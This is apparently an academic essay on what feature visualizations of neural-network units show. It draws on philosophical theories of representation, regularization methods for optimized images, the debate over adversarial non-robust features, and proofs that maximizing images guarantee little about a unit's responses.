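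Karen Neander works out what the state represents by looking at the system that produces it. A frog's visual system responds to how things look and cannot detect whether they are nutritious. Natural selection cannot favor a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so Neander holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, the frog is right about the pellet. It can still make mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

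Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to argue against Millikan's approach. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has ever seen one. Pietroski points out that a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to get to a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and replies that animals must be able to represent properties they cannot sense, since otherwise a tortoise could not think that there is food ahead.

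Neander's account fits the kimu better, and it fits how vision scientists explain perception, since their explanations start from visible features. It has more difficulty with concepts such as water, whose defining chemistry nobody can see. But it is a theory of sensory states, so this difficulty shows only that it needs supplementing.

Fodor objected to both versions. If every fly in a pond is a small, dark moving thing and nothing else there is, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark moving things are equally useful, so selection cannot favor one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply works for hearts, but it cannot show whether Millikan or Neander is right, because the fly's appearance and its food value both helped to keep the frog alive.

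The two theories also differ on what unit 143 represents. Suppose later layers use its activation to raise the scores for dog breeds. On an account like Millikan's, the unit would then probably represent dogs and be wrong about the spoon. On an account like Neander's, it would probably represent a furry texture, which the spoon may have. Feature visualization is more useful for applying Neander's account, since it shows something about the visual patterns the unit is sensitive to. But even Neander would not equate what the unit represents with the pattern that activates it most.

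### What training selected a unit for

Applying these theories to a network requires something to take the place of evolution. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of a living person. This "Swampman" has no history of selection, so on the classical teleological theories none of its states has any content. Landau and Keren discuss the case because artificial networks did not evolve either. They recommend Nicholas Shea's account, which allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. On his account, Swampman would start without settled content and acquire it as feedback stabilized successful behavior.

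A trained network has a history of feedback, but it is hard to say what that history selected any single unit for. Natural selection preserved some variants of the frog's detector and eliminated others, but training normally adjusts all the weights of one network together, so there were never several versions of unit 143 competing. Justin Garson has argued for a broader notion of selection that includes keeping some things and losing others without any copying. Even on that notion, we would have to identify what the unit did that made training preserve its weights.

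There are several candidates for what the unit represents. It responded to fur, which raised the scores for dogs, which made the labels more accurate, and each of these steps helped, as with the frog. Most of the training photographs of dogs also show fur, so they give little basis for choosing between the two. The helpful feature may not even belong to the animal. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) recalls a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a unit in such a network responds to snow, one could say that training selected it for detecting snow, or for detecting the animal that usually stood in it.

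Some responses may have no function. Weights start out random, and training puts no pressure on the network to remove a response that does no harm. Unit 143 may respond to the spoon only because this never caused the network to give a wrong label.

Researchers can investigate this history more easily than biologists can investigate a frog's ancestry. They can save copies of the network during training, see which photographs changed the unit's weights, and train new networks on photographs in which fur and dogs don't always appear together. Feature visualization cannot replace this work because the picture it produces depends only on the final weights and the optimizer's settings, and would be the same for a network that acquired those weights by accident.

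*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general difficulty for teleological theories. They explain what a state represents within a system that already uses its states as representations, but not how a system comes to use them that way. So researchers have to establish how a network's later layers use a unit before the unit's function can determine what it represents.

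### Criteria for networks

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for when part of a network represents a property: its activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Researchers can test these criteria on a finished network without knowing its history. Harding developed them for language models, but they apply equally well to image networks.

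**Information.** Let h be the activation, which varies from input to input, and let Z be the property, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. The information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If half the photographs contain dogs, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose that knowing the activation always makes one answer 90 percent likely. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information. To test for such information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict Z from the activations, and check it on new inputs.

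Harding stresses that this kind of information is a property of the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. If h never varies, I(Z; h) is zero. A feature visualization provides one input and one activation, which is not enough to calculate the information. Generating more pictures would help only a little, because they all push the unit to the top of its range and none is a photograph of the kind the network has to label. Two units could have the same feature visualization even if one responds to nearly every dog and the other to hardly any.

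To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher alters the activation so that probes can no longer recover the property from it, then checks whether the network does worse. The alteration should leave all other information intact. In Harding's example, a language model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence about a man with some children. An intervention meant to hide whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, and this disruption could be what causes its mistakes.

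This requirement is especially hard to meet for a unit that outputs one number. If that number carries information about both dogs and fur, almost any change that removes the information about dogs will also remove the information about fur. The experiment can then show that the network uses the unit, but not whether the network uses it as a sign of dogs or of fur. Harding's test works better on groups of neurons, where different combinations can carry different information.

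Feature visualization does not test how the network uses a unit. The optimizer maximizes a function f(x) that depends only on the layers up to that unit. If the weights in all the later layers were replaced with random ones, the picture for unit 143 would stay the same, although the network could no longer classify images. We do know how the network uses a neuron in the last layer, because its activation is the score for a label, but we know this from the neuron's position and not from the picture.

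**Misrepresentation.** An activation misrepresents a property if later layers use it as a sign that the input has the property when it does not, and correcting the activation would improve the network's output. To test this for the spoon, a researcher could lower unit 143's activation for that photograph to a level typical of photographs without dogs, changing as little else as possible. If the network then labeled the spoon more accurately, that would be evidence that the unit had misrepresented it as a dog. Feature visualization cannot provide such evidence, because it optimizes the input to increase the activation without any test of whether the response is correct.

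Philosophers disagree about whether this last criterion belongs on the list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three of Harding's criteria as its definition of a representation. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thinks the possibility of misrepresentation is a test that any good theory of content should pass, not something that determines content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for beliefs but keeps close equivalents of information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects that Harding's criteria make representation depend on a particular task. Under Harding's criteria, a unit might represent dogs when the network sorts breeds but not when it sorts indoor scenes from outdoor ones.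 This dependence on the task makes claims about units less general but easier to test.

According to Freiesleben, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the network receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role). For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Freiesleben means "represents" in the sense that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. His two criteria do not require that a unit can be wrong, so even if a unit met both, we would not know whether the spoon is a mistake.

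A feature visualization can help researchers investigate coactivation. If viewers see a dog's head in the picture, researchers can reasonably check whether photographs of dogs activate the unit. But the picture is not itself an instance of a dog, and Freiesleben shares the worries about the optimizer's settings and the viewer's expectations. His main objection is that activation maximization reveals nothing about a unit's functional role. Researchers need ablation or steering to study that role.

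### Whether single units represent concepts at all

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz is more cautious about the evidence for concepts in individual units than Freiesleben suggests. Freiesleben names him as someone who finds that evidence compelling. Räz argues that networks learn how concepts are related, and his main evidence comes from network dissection. David Bau and colleagues developed this method, which compares the region of a photograph where a unit is most active with regions labeled as particular objects, textures or colors. In a network trained to recognize scenes such as airfields and hangars, they found a unit whose active regions matched airplanes, although airplanes were not among the network's training labels. Räz takes this as evidence that the network learned something about what hangars contain.

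But Räz calls the detection of the concepts themselves unreliable. Network dissection can match a unit only to concepts on a fixed list, and the best match may be wrong if the right concept is missing. Feature visualization has no such list, but a person still has to interpret the picture. He compares this to W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at something does not settle what a word refers to. A unit that people take to detect planes may instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

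Räz proposes using several methods and trusting a result more when they agree. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial images labeled for body parts and textures as well as animals. The second proposal is more promising because artificial images can separate features that usually occur together. Agreement between methods is less helpful if they all start from similar examples. If dogs always have fur in the photographs, a fur detector could look like a dog detector under every method.

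Freiesleben replies that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak even by its own standards. Network dissection scores a match as the overlap between the unit's active region and the labeled region, divided by the total area the two cover. Bau and colleagues counted a score of 4 percent as a match, and the best examples they showed reached only about 30 percent. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts on the list matched any unit. Freiesleben also cites a follow-up study in which removing units reduced performance on a class by only around 8 percent on average.

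These figures make it hard to single out one unit as the airplane unit, but they don't show that the units represent nothing. A unit that responded to every airplane's tail and to nothing else would be an excellent tail detector, yet it would score only about 10 percent for airplanes if the tail took up a tenth of the plane. Freiesleben also infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. But if the units can substitute for one another, removing a few might do little harm even if removing all of them would do a lot.

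Räz and Freiesleben disagree less than they appear to. Räz accepts that networks spread concepts across many neurons and even several layers, and Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. But Freiesleben doubts that they store these concepts in single units.

Other skeptics go further. Florian Boge argues that networks learn only stand-ins for concepts, which function like the concepts in some contexts but don't capture their meaning. Phillip Kieval rejects the whole approach of explaining networks through representations. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos think researchers should study patterns across many neurons, and they found that discouraging units from specializing in particular classes can improve a network's performance. Networks therefore don't need such specialized units to perform well, but this finding doesn't settle what the units represent in networks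 that do have them.

Researchers who accept the skeptics' advice can still use feature visualization by optimizing an image for a combination of neurons. But they must choose among a vast number of combinations, some of which will match a concept by chance. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model. In a large network, finding a combination that responds to dogs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the researcher corrects for the number of combinations that could have matched.

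## What the optimizer and its constraints add to the picture

On an account like Neander's, what a unit represents depends on the visual patterns it is sensitive to. A feature visualization helps identify those patterns only if what appears in the image comes from the unit and not from how researchers set up the search.

### Optimizing without constraints

When researchers optimize an image with no constraints, it usually fills with high-frequency noise, patterns whose brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". Adjusting the step size did not remove the noise. After a very long run, some of what the neuron seemed to detect appeared, but the noise still dominated.

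Part of the cause is how the networks are built. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, so they apply each detector at every second position and shrink the image. Along one row, a detector three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 affects the layer's output in two places, but pixel 4 affects it in only one. Pixel 3 therefore tends to get a larger gradient than pixel 4, and across a whole image these differences form a checkerboard. Pooling, which often replaces a small patch of activations with the largest of them, also produces such patterns, because only the largest activation passes the gradient back. The optimizer adds the gradient to the image at every step, so the pattern builds up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

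The network is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbors, so the checkerboard reflects a real property rather than an error in the calculation. The network did not necessarily learn this sensitivity from photographs.

The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labeled a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after a change too small for people to see. A common way to make such an image is to follow the gradient, as in feature visualization, but to start from a photograph and stay very close to it.

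A single neuron shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. If its activation is w·x + b, then changing every pixel value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the activation by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear unit's weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value shifts by ε = 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the activation rises by about 15. The added pattern looks like noise where neighboring weights have different signs. Deep networks are more complicated, but Buckner explains that small differences can accumulate through their layers in a similar way.

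### Ways to suppress the noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the remedies on a spectrum from no constraint to dataset examples, where the search is limited to real photographs. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but they also bring back the problem of the bird and the branch, because things that appear together in photographs will also appear together in the pictures.

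The mildest remedies penalize rapid changes in brightness. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both reduce the noise, but they also weaken edges, because an edge is a rapid change too. If a unit detects a fine mesh, a strong enough penalty will remove the mesh from its picture. Some researchers use a filter that blurs the image but preserves its edges, which helps slightly.

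Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image before each optimization step, by at most 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5 percent. Although these changes are small, they are often more effective. But they also make it harder to see whether a unit is sensitive to exact positions or angles.

Fourier parameterization represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples, and has the optimizer adjust these waves instead of the pixels. The waves are scaled so that broad patterns are easier to build up than fine ones. *Feature Visualization* does not place this technique on its spectrum of regularization, because the technique doesn't change which images produce the highest activation. It does change the path the optimizer takes, and so may change which local maximum it reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the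 technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. Their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, so stopping at 2,560 steps also affected the pictures.

The strongest remedy short of using real photographs is a learned generator, a second network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. The optimizer adjusts the list, so every image it tries looks something like a photograph. Neuroscientists use generators similarly to find images that excite brain cells. Generators produce the most realistic optimized images, but a viewer cannot tell whether a detail appears because it activates the unit or because the generator tends to add it. A generator trained on photographs of dogs might add eyes to a furry shape even if the unit responds only to fur.

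Some newer methods steer an image generator with text, which can add even more to the picture. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated a series of images for one feature while also rewarding them for matching a fixed text description. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the images came to show something quite different. Judged by activation alone, the images would have been about equally good pictures of the feature.

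*Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows how much the other settings matter. Its method alters a photograph to raise a unit's activation, with a penalty for changing the network's internal activity too much. A weak penalty let the image drift far from the photograph, and a very strong one prevented any meaningful change. New shapes appeared when the penalty applied to a deep layer, whereas earlier layers gave more restrained results. The paper also warns against reading too much into the changes. Raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph altered the image considerably, although the iguana had strongly suppressed that score. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana.

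### MACO and VITAL

The Fourier technique worked well on older networks, but Fel and colleagues report that it fails on newer ones, no matter how many random movements researchers add. They used it to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet labels in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. On average, the pictures contained much more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG.

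Their own method, MACO, limits fine detail directly. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average across a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases, and F⁻¹ for the operation that turns the waves back into an image. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so MACO can still form recognizable shapes, but it cannot fill the image with fine noise. It needs no penalty, and the only random changes it needs at each step are added noise and a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average.

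Fel and colleagues tested pictures made from one vision transformer on six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 64 to 96 percent of the MACO pictures received the intended label, compared with 25 to 61 percent of those made with the Fourier technique. This suggests the MACO pictures depend less on the quirks of one network. But they might score well just because they look more like photographs, which all the classifiers can label.

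The more realistic pictures produced lower activations. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and added noise, the average score for the intended label more than doubled, from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures looked less like photographs. They acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to show some of what a network responds to. For example, MACO could not show it if a unit responded most to fine stripes covering the whole image, because MACO fixes the overall amount of fine detail.

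*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The references can be pieces of photographs that strongly activate the unit. The method adjusts a new image until its activations in several earlier layers resemble those for the references. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions in the new image and in the references, then reduces the squared differences between the sorted lists. Sorting discards position, so the new image doesn't have to copy the layout of any photograph. It still can't simply repeat one detail, because a picture packed with eyes would activate an eye channel in too many places.

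The reference images may share irrelevant content. If animals often stand on grass, a neuron that detects ears will tend to be active alongside channels that respond to grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. Its pictures usually make the intended class clear, and Görgün and colleagues report a user study in support of the method. But the pictures show what is typical of the reference images, after the weighting has removed what seems irrelevant. If the reference images never show a furry texture without an animal, VITAL is unlikely to reveal that the texture alone would activate the unit.

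### Choosing how hard to push

Zhou and colleagues treat realism and activation as a trade-off and calculate the best compromise. They look for a whole distribution of images, q, instead of a single image. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among natural images, and s(x) the unit's activation for it. The average activation under q must reach a chosen target, and q should otherwise stay as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a limited set of images is

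KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

This is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q gives more weight to images that are rare under p. Because the method minimizes this quantity, they call it KL-minimal. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

where the sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every image and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how much activation counts, and a higher target requires a higher β. The formula follows from the fact that, at the best compromise, moving a little probability from one image to another cannot improve the balance. This requires log[q(x)/p(x)] − βs(x) to be the same for every image, and rearranging gives the formula.

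To see the effect of β, suppose there are only three kinds of image, and the unit responds moderately to fur and very strongly to one noise pattern that almost never occurs.

| Kind of image | How common (p) | Activation (s) | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | about 0.99 | 0 | 40% | under 0.001% |
| Photographs of fur | 0.01 | 5 | 60% | 0.09% |
| A noise pattern | 10⁻¹² | 20 | 0.02% | 99.9% |

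At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of fur by e⁵, or about 148, which gives 1.48. It multiplies the weight of the noise by e²⁰, or about 485 million, but the noise is so rare that the result is only about 0.0005. Fur makes up 60 percent of the total for all three, which is about 2.47. At β = 2, the weight of fur is 0.01·e¹⁰, or about 220, and the weight of the noise is 10⁻¹²·e⁴⁰, or about 235,000. The two are equal at a β of about 1.54. A researcher who used a β below that value would conclude that the unit detects fur, and one who used a higher β would conclude that it responds to noise, though the unit and its activations are the same in both cases.

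Ordinary feature visualization involves the same choice. If the penalty R(x) is −log p(x), the image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) also maximizes q(x) when β = 1/λ. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling β. Zhou and colleagues point out that any regularizer contains a hidden assumption about which images are common, because using the penalty means treating an image's probability as proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Penalizing total variation, for example, amounts to assuming that smooth images are common.

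Zhou and colleagues add that even the most probable single image can be unrepresentative. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence includes about 400 tails. For the same reason, the image at the peak of a distribution may have little in common with most of the images in it. Dataset examples have a different weakness. If researchers select photographs above a minimum activation, many may barely exceed it, so a small change in the minimum can change the selection.

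Zhou and colleagues generate images from q with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. At each step, they also push the image toward a higher activation. They applied this method to 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92, at similar activations. The new method's pictures were therefore easier to interpret, but the ratings don't measure whether those interpretations correctly predicted what else would activate the features.

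The diffusion model has the same problem as any learned generator, because its training determines which images count as common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the four photographs that activated the feature most strongly. In the invented example, setting the target to 5, which is the activation for fur, would give fur about 85 percent of the probability and noise about 4 percent. Matching the activation of photographs is sensible for learning how the unit responds to them, but it mostly excludes the patterns that activate the unit most strongly.

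### Is the noise an artifact?

All of these methods try to suppress the noise. That makes sense if the noise is a side effect of the network's structure, but not if the network uses such patterns to classify photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks do use patterns that people cannot see.

They call any function f that assigns a number to an image a feature, so this is a broader use of the word than for sparse autoencoders. With two categories, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it remains useful even when an adversary changes each image slightly to make the feature as misleading as possible:

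E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0

where E is the average over images and the minimum covers all the permitted changes δ. A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong category. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) shows images that contain only non-robust features, and they look like noise to people.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and altered each photograph almost imperceptibly so that a trained network put it in the wrong category. They then changed each label to match the network's answer. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

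The new network was right 63.3 percent of the time when the wrong categories were chosen at random, and 43.7 percent when a fixed rule replaced each category with another. Normal training gave 95.3 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because everything visible in the training photographs pointed to the wrong answer. The network must have learned from the nearly invisible changes, so these must have contained information that also helps to classify real photographs.

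Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that, in feature visualization, the priors researchers use to make explanations clearer "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". On this view, a regularizer that removes high-frequency patterns may remove some of what the network relies on.

The journal Distill then invited other researchers to comment. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of them replicated the experiment, although both had been skeptical. One of the two also found adversarial examples that behave differently. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered photographs to fool one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. These photographs fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time. They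 fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled it 52.1 percent of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's altered photographs classified only 2.5 percent of unaltered photographs correctly.

Some adversarial patterns contain information about photographs, while others exploit the peculiarities of one network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to deny that the second kind could exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

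The invisible patterns may also be connected to visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some small patterns look meaningless on their own but are entangled with features people can recognize. Suppressing the noise in a unit's picture may lose little if that noise is a fragment of fur texture, but if it is an independent clue, such as an artifact of the training photographs, the cleaned-up picture leaves out part of what the unit responds to.

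The experiments in this debate altered photographs to change a network's labels, so they do not settle what the noise means when someone maximizes a middle-layer unit. Researchers could adapt Nakkiran's test by checking whether the noise also activates similar units in separately trained networks. They could also remove the fine detail from photographs that activate the unit and measure how far its activation falls.

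Buckner thinks artifacts are a third possibility besides real features and random noise. A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact, produced partly by the light and partly by the lens. It is not part of the scene, but it can be useful for prediction because it indicates where the light is coming from. Networks might produce useful artifacts too. But Buckner warns against treating a feature as an artifact just because people cannot see it. Many birds see colors that humans cannot, and those colors may matter when they choose a mate.

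Buckner suggests varying the method to see whether the feature persists, and intervening on the feature to see whether this has the expected effects. Researchers have already had some success with the first approach. Some image-generating networks used to produce checkerboards in their pictures, which researchers traced to the stride and found ways to reduce. The checkerboards in feature visualization have a similar cause, so there is a good case for calling them artifacts, but that case does not extend to every other high-frequency pattern. Buckner also notes that whether something is an artifact depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a unit behaves on photographs may want to remove the checkerboard, while someone looking for ways to attack the network would want to keep it.

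### Adversarially trained networks

Engineers can also change the network instead of the visualization method. In adversarial training, they alter each training photograph within a small limit to cause the largest possible error, then adjust the weights to reduce that error. This discourages the network from relying on non-robust features. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often in the feature visualizations of such networks. According to *Feature Accentuation*, earlier researchers needed either an adversarially trained network or a separate generator to edit photographs convincingly.

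Style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another by matching activations, provides related evidence. Reiichiro Nakano, one of the commenters in Distill, found that adversarially trained networks produced better-looking results. Engstrom and colleagues responded by measuring how much a small change to an image could alter a layer's activations, relative to the usual difference in activations between two images. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, two older networks, were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained network. This may help explain why feature visualization worked better on VGG than on newer networks, though the experiment did not test this.

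The clearer pictures fit the view that ordinary networks rely on invisible features and that adversarial training stops them from doing so. But they don't prove it, because adversarial training also reduces sensitivity to patterns that were never useful. In a simplified mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training can make a classifier less sensitive to some useful information. They describe this as imposing a prior on what the classifier learns.

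Adversarial training builds the human preference for visible patterns into the network instead of the optimizer. A picture of a unit in such a network may need less regularization and be more faithful to that unit. It is still weak evidence about ordinary networks, even those trained on the same photographs, because they may rely on different patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This is plausible for a single picture, but a researcher could report in words that a unit responds to both fur and fine patterns people cannot see, and measure how much each contributes. That explanation would be faithful and understandable, even though nobody could picture all of it.

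### Tuning the method until the pictures make sense

Researchers often choose a regularizer by looking at the pictures it produces. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularization a "pre-interpretation", because it expresses what activates a unit in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result. His example is a network that Yahoo built to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh generated images with the lowest possible scores from the network, and many showed hills and streams. Nearly everything is not pornography, so there is no obvious reason for the lowest-scoring images to be landscapes. Goh suspected that the training photographs had included such scenes as examples of acceptable images. The learned generator he used may also have contributed to the scenery. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one.

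An essay on the website of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems is more directly critical. It describes how the computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, while the researchers repeatedly adjust the procedure, keeping changes that make the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries several statistical analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. That result cannot confirm a hypothesis, because the psychologist would have tried more analyses if it had not been significant. The essay concludes that intelligible pictures obtained this way do not show that the network itself is intelligible.

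This criticism damages general claims more than specific ones, such as the claim that a particular unit responds to fur. If researchers keep changing their methods until the pictures make sense, it is not surprising that many units seem to detect familiar things. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the same basic settings for most of their pictures, and those settings did not make every unit look furry. A method tuned this way could still favor familiar textures in general.

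Newer methods measure their results, but this has not solved the problem. Fel and colleagues score pictures partly by how closely they resemble photographs, and Zhou and colleagues use automatic ratings of image quality. A method can score better on such measures by making more natural pictures, even if they are no more faithful to the unit. Fel and colleagues accept that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

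The essay nevertheless defends feature visualization as exploratory research. Researchers who have no clear hypothesis about a unit can use a legible picture to form one, as long as nobody mistakes the picture for a test. Offert (2018), in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art*, similarly considers the pictures useful for studying art with computers if people accept that the pictures represent things in a peculiar way.

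*Towards Open Computer Vision Methods* (2020) reports that feature visualization suggested a network trained to detect portraits relied heavily on drapery, which its users had not expected. Like the arms attached to Google's dumbbells, the drapery shows that a method tuned to produce legible pictures can still produce ones that surprise researchers. Researchers can test whether the network relies on drapery by covering the drapery in real portraits and measuring whether the network still detects them. To test the broader claim that units are intelligible, researchers would have to fix their settings in advance, visualize a new set of units, and count the pictures that make no sense as well as those that do.

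## What mathematics allows one to infer from a maximum

Suppose an optimizer worked perfectly and found the one image that activates a unit most. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of function, this image would guarantee almost nothing about how the unit responds to other images.

### The prediction task

Geirhos and colleagues reason that anyone who understands a unit should be able to predict its activation. They treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function f that turns the list into an activation, also between 0 and 1. The user learns the function's lowest and highest values and an image at which each occurs:

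Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The user then applies a rule, called a decoder, that turns these four facts into a prediction for every other image. The decoder can be a formula or a person's judgment. The decoder's score is the largest error it makes on any image.

This set-up favors feature visualization, because real optimizers often miss the maximum. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows that activation maximization fails to find the best input even for some simple functions built from ReLUs, neurons that output zero when their total input is negative. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This means no efficient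 algorithm can do it for every network unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

One decoder needs no pictures at all. It predicts the midpoint of the range for every image, and since the true activation lies somewhere in the range,

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The error is therefore at most half the range. The pictures help only if some decoder that uses them can guarantee a smaller error.

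### Two units with the same picture

No decoder can do this for neural networks in general. For any decoder and any unit whose activation varies, there is a unit with the same four facts on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range.

The proof needs only one pixel. Suppose the activation is 0 when the pixel is black (x = 0) and 1 when it is white (x = 1). Two functions that fit are

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

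f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The first stays at 0 until the pixel is medium gray and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by medium gray and stays there. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1, and the user cannot know which unit is in the network. A prediction of 0.5 misses both by 0.5, and any other prediction misses one of them by more. The user cannot even tell whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum, which is the easiest task that Geirhos and colleagues consider. (Strictly, f₁ has its minimum at every shade from black to medium gray, and the user hears only about black. Tilting the flat parts slightly removes such ties and hardly changes the error.)

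With steeper functions, a decoder can be wrong about nearly all shades of gray, not just one. Suppose one unit stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises sharply to 1, while another reaches 1 by x = 0.01. The first responds only to inputs almost identical to the one that maximizes it, and the second responds to almost every input, yet their feature visualizations are the same. Their responses differ by the whole range on 98 percent of shades, so any prediction based on that visualization is wrong by at least 0.49 on average for at least one of them.

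### What extra knowledge buys

A user who knows something about the unit can rule out some candidate functions. Geirhos and colleagues analyzed ten classes of function, from those about which the user knows nothing to constant functions.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the pictures guarantee a good prediction? | Can they guarantee telling whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
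|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some training data as well as possible | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as pixels brighten (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
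| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
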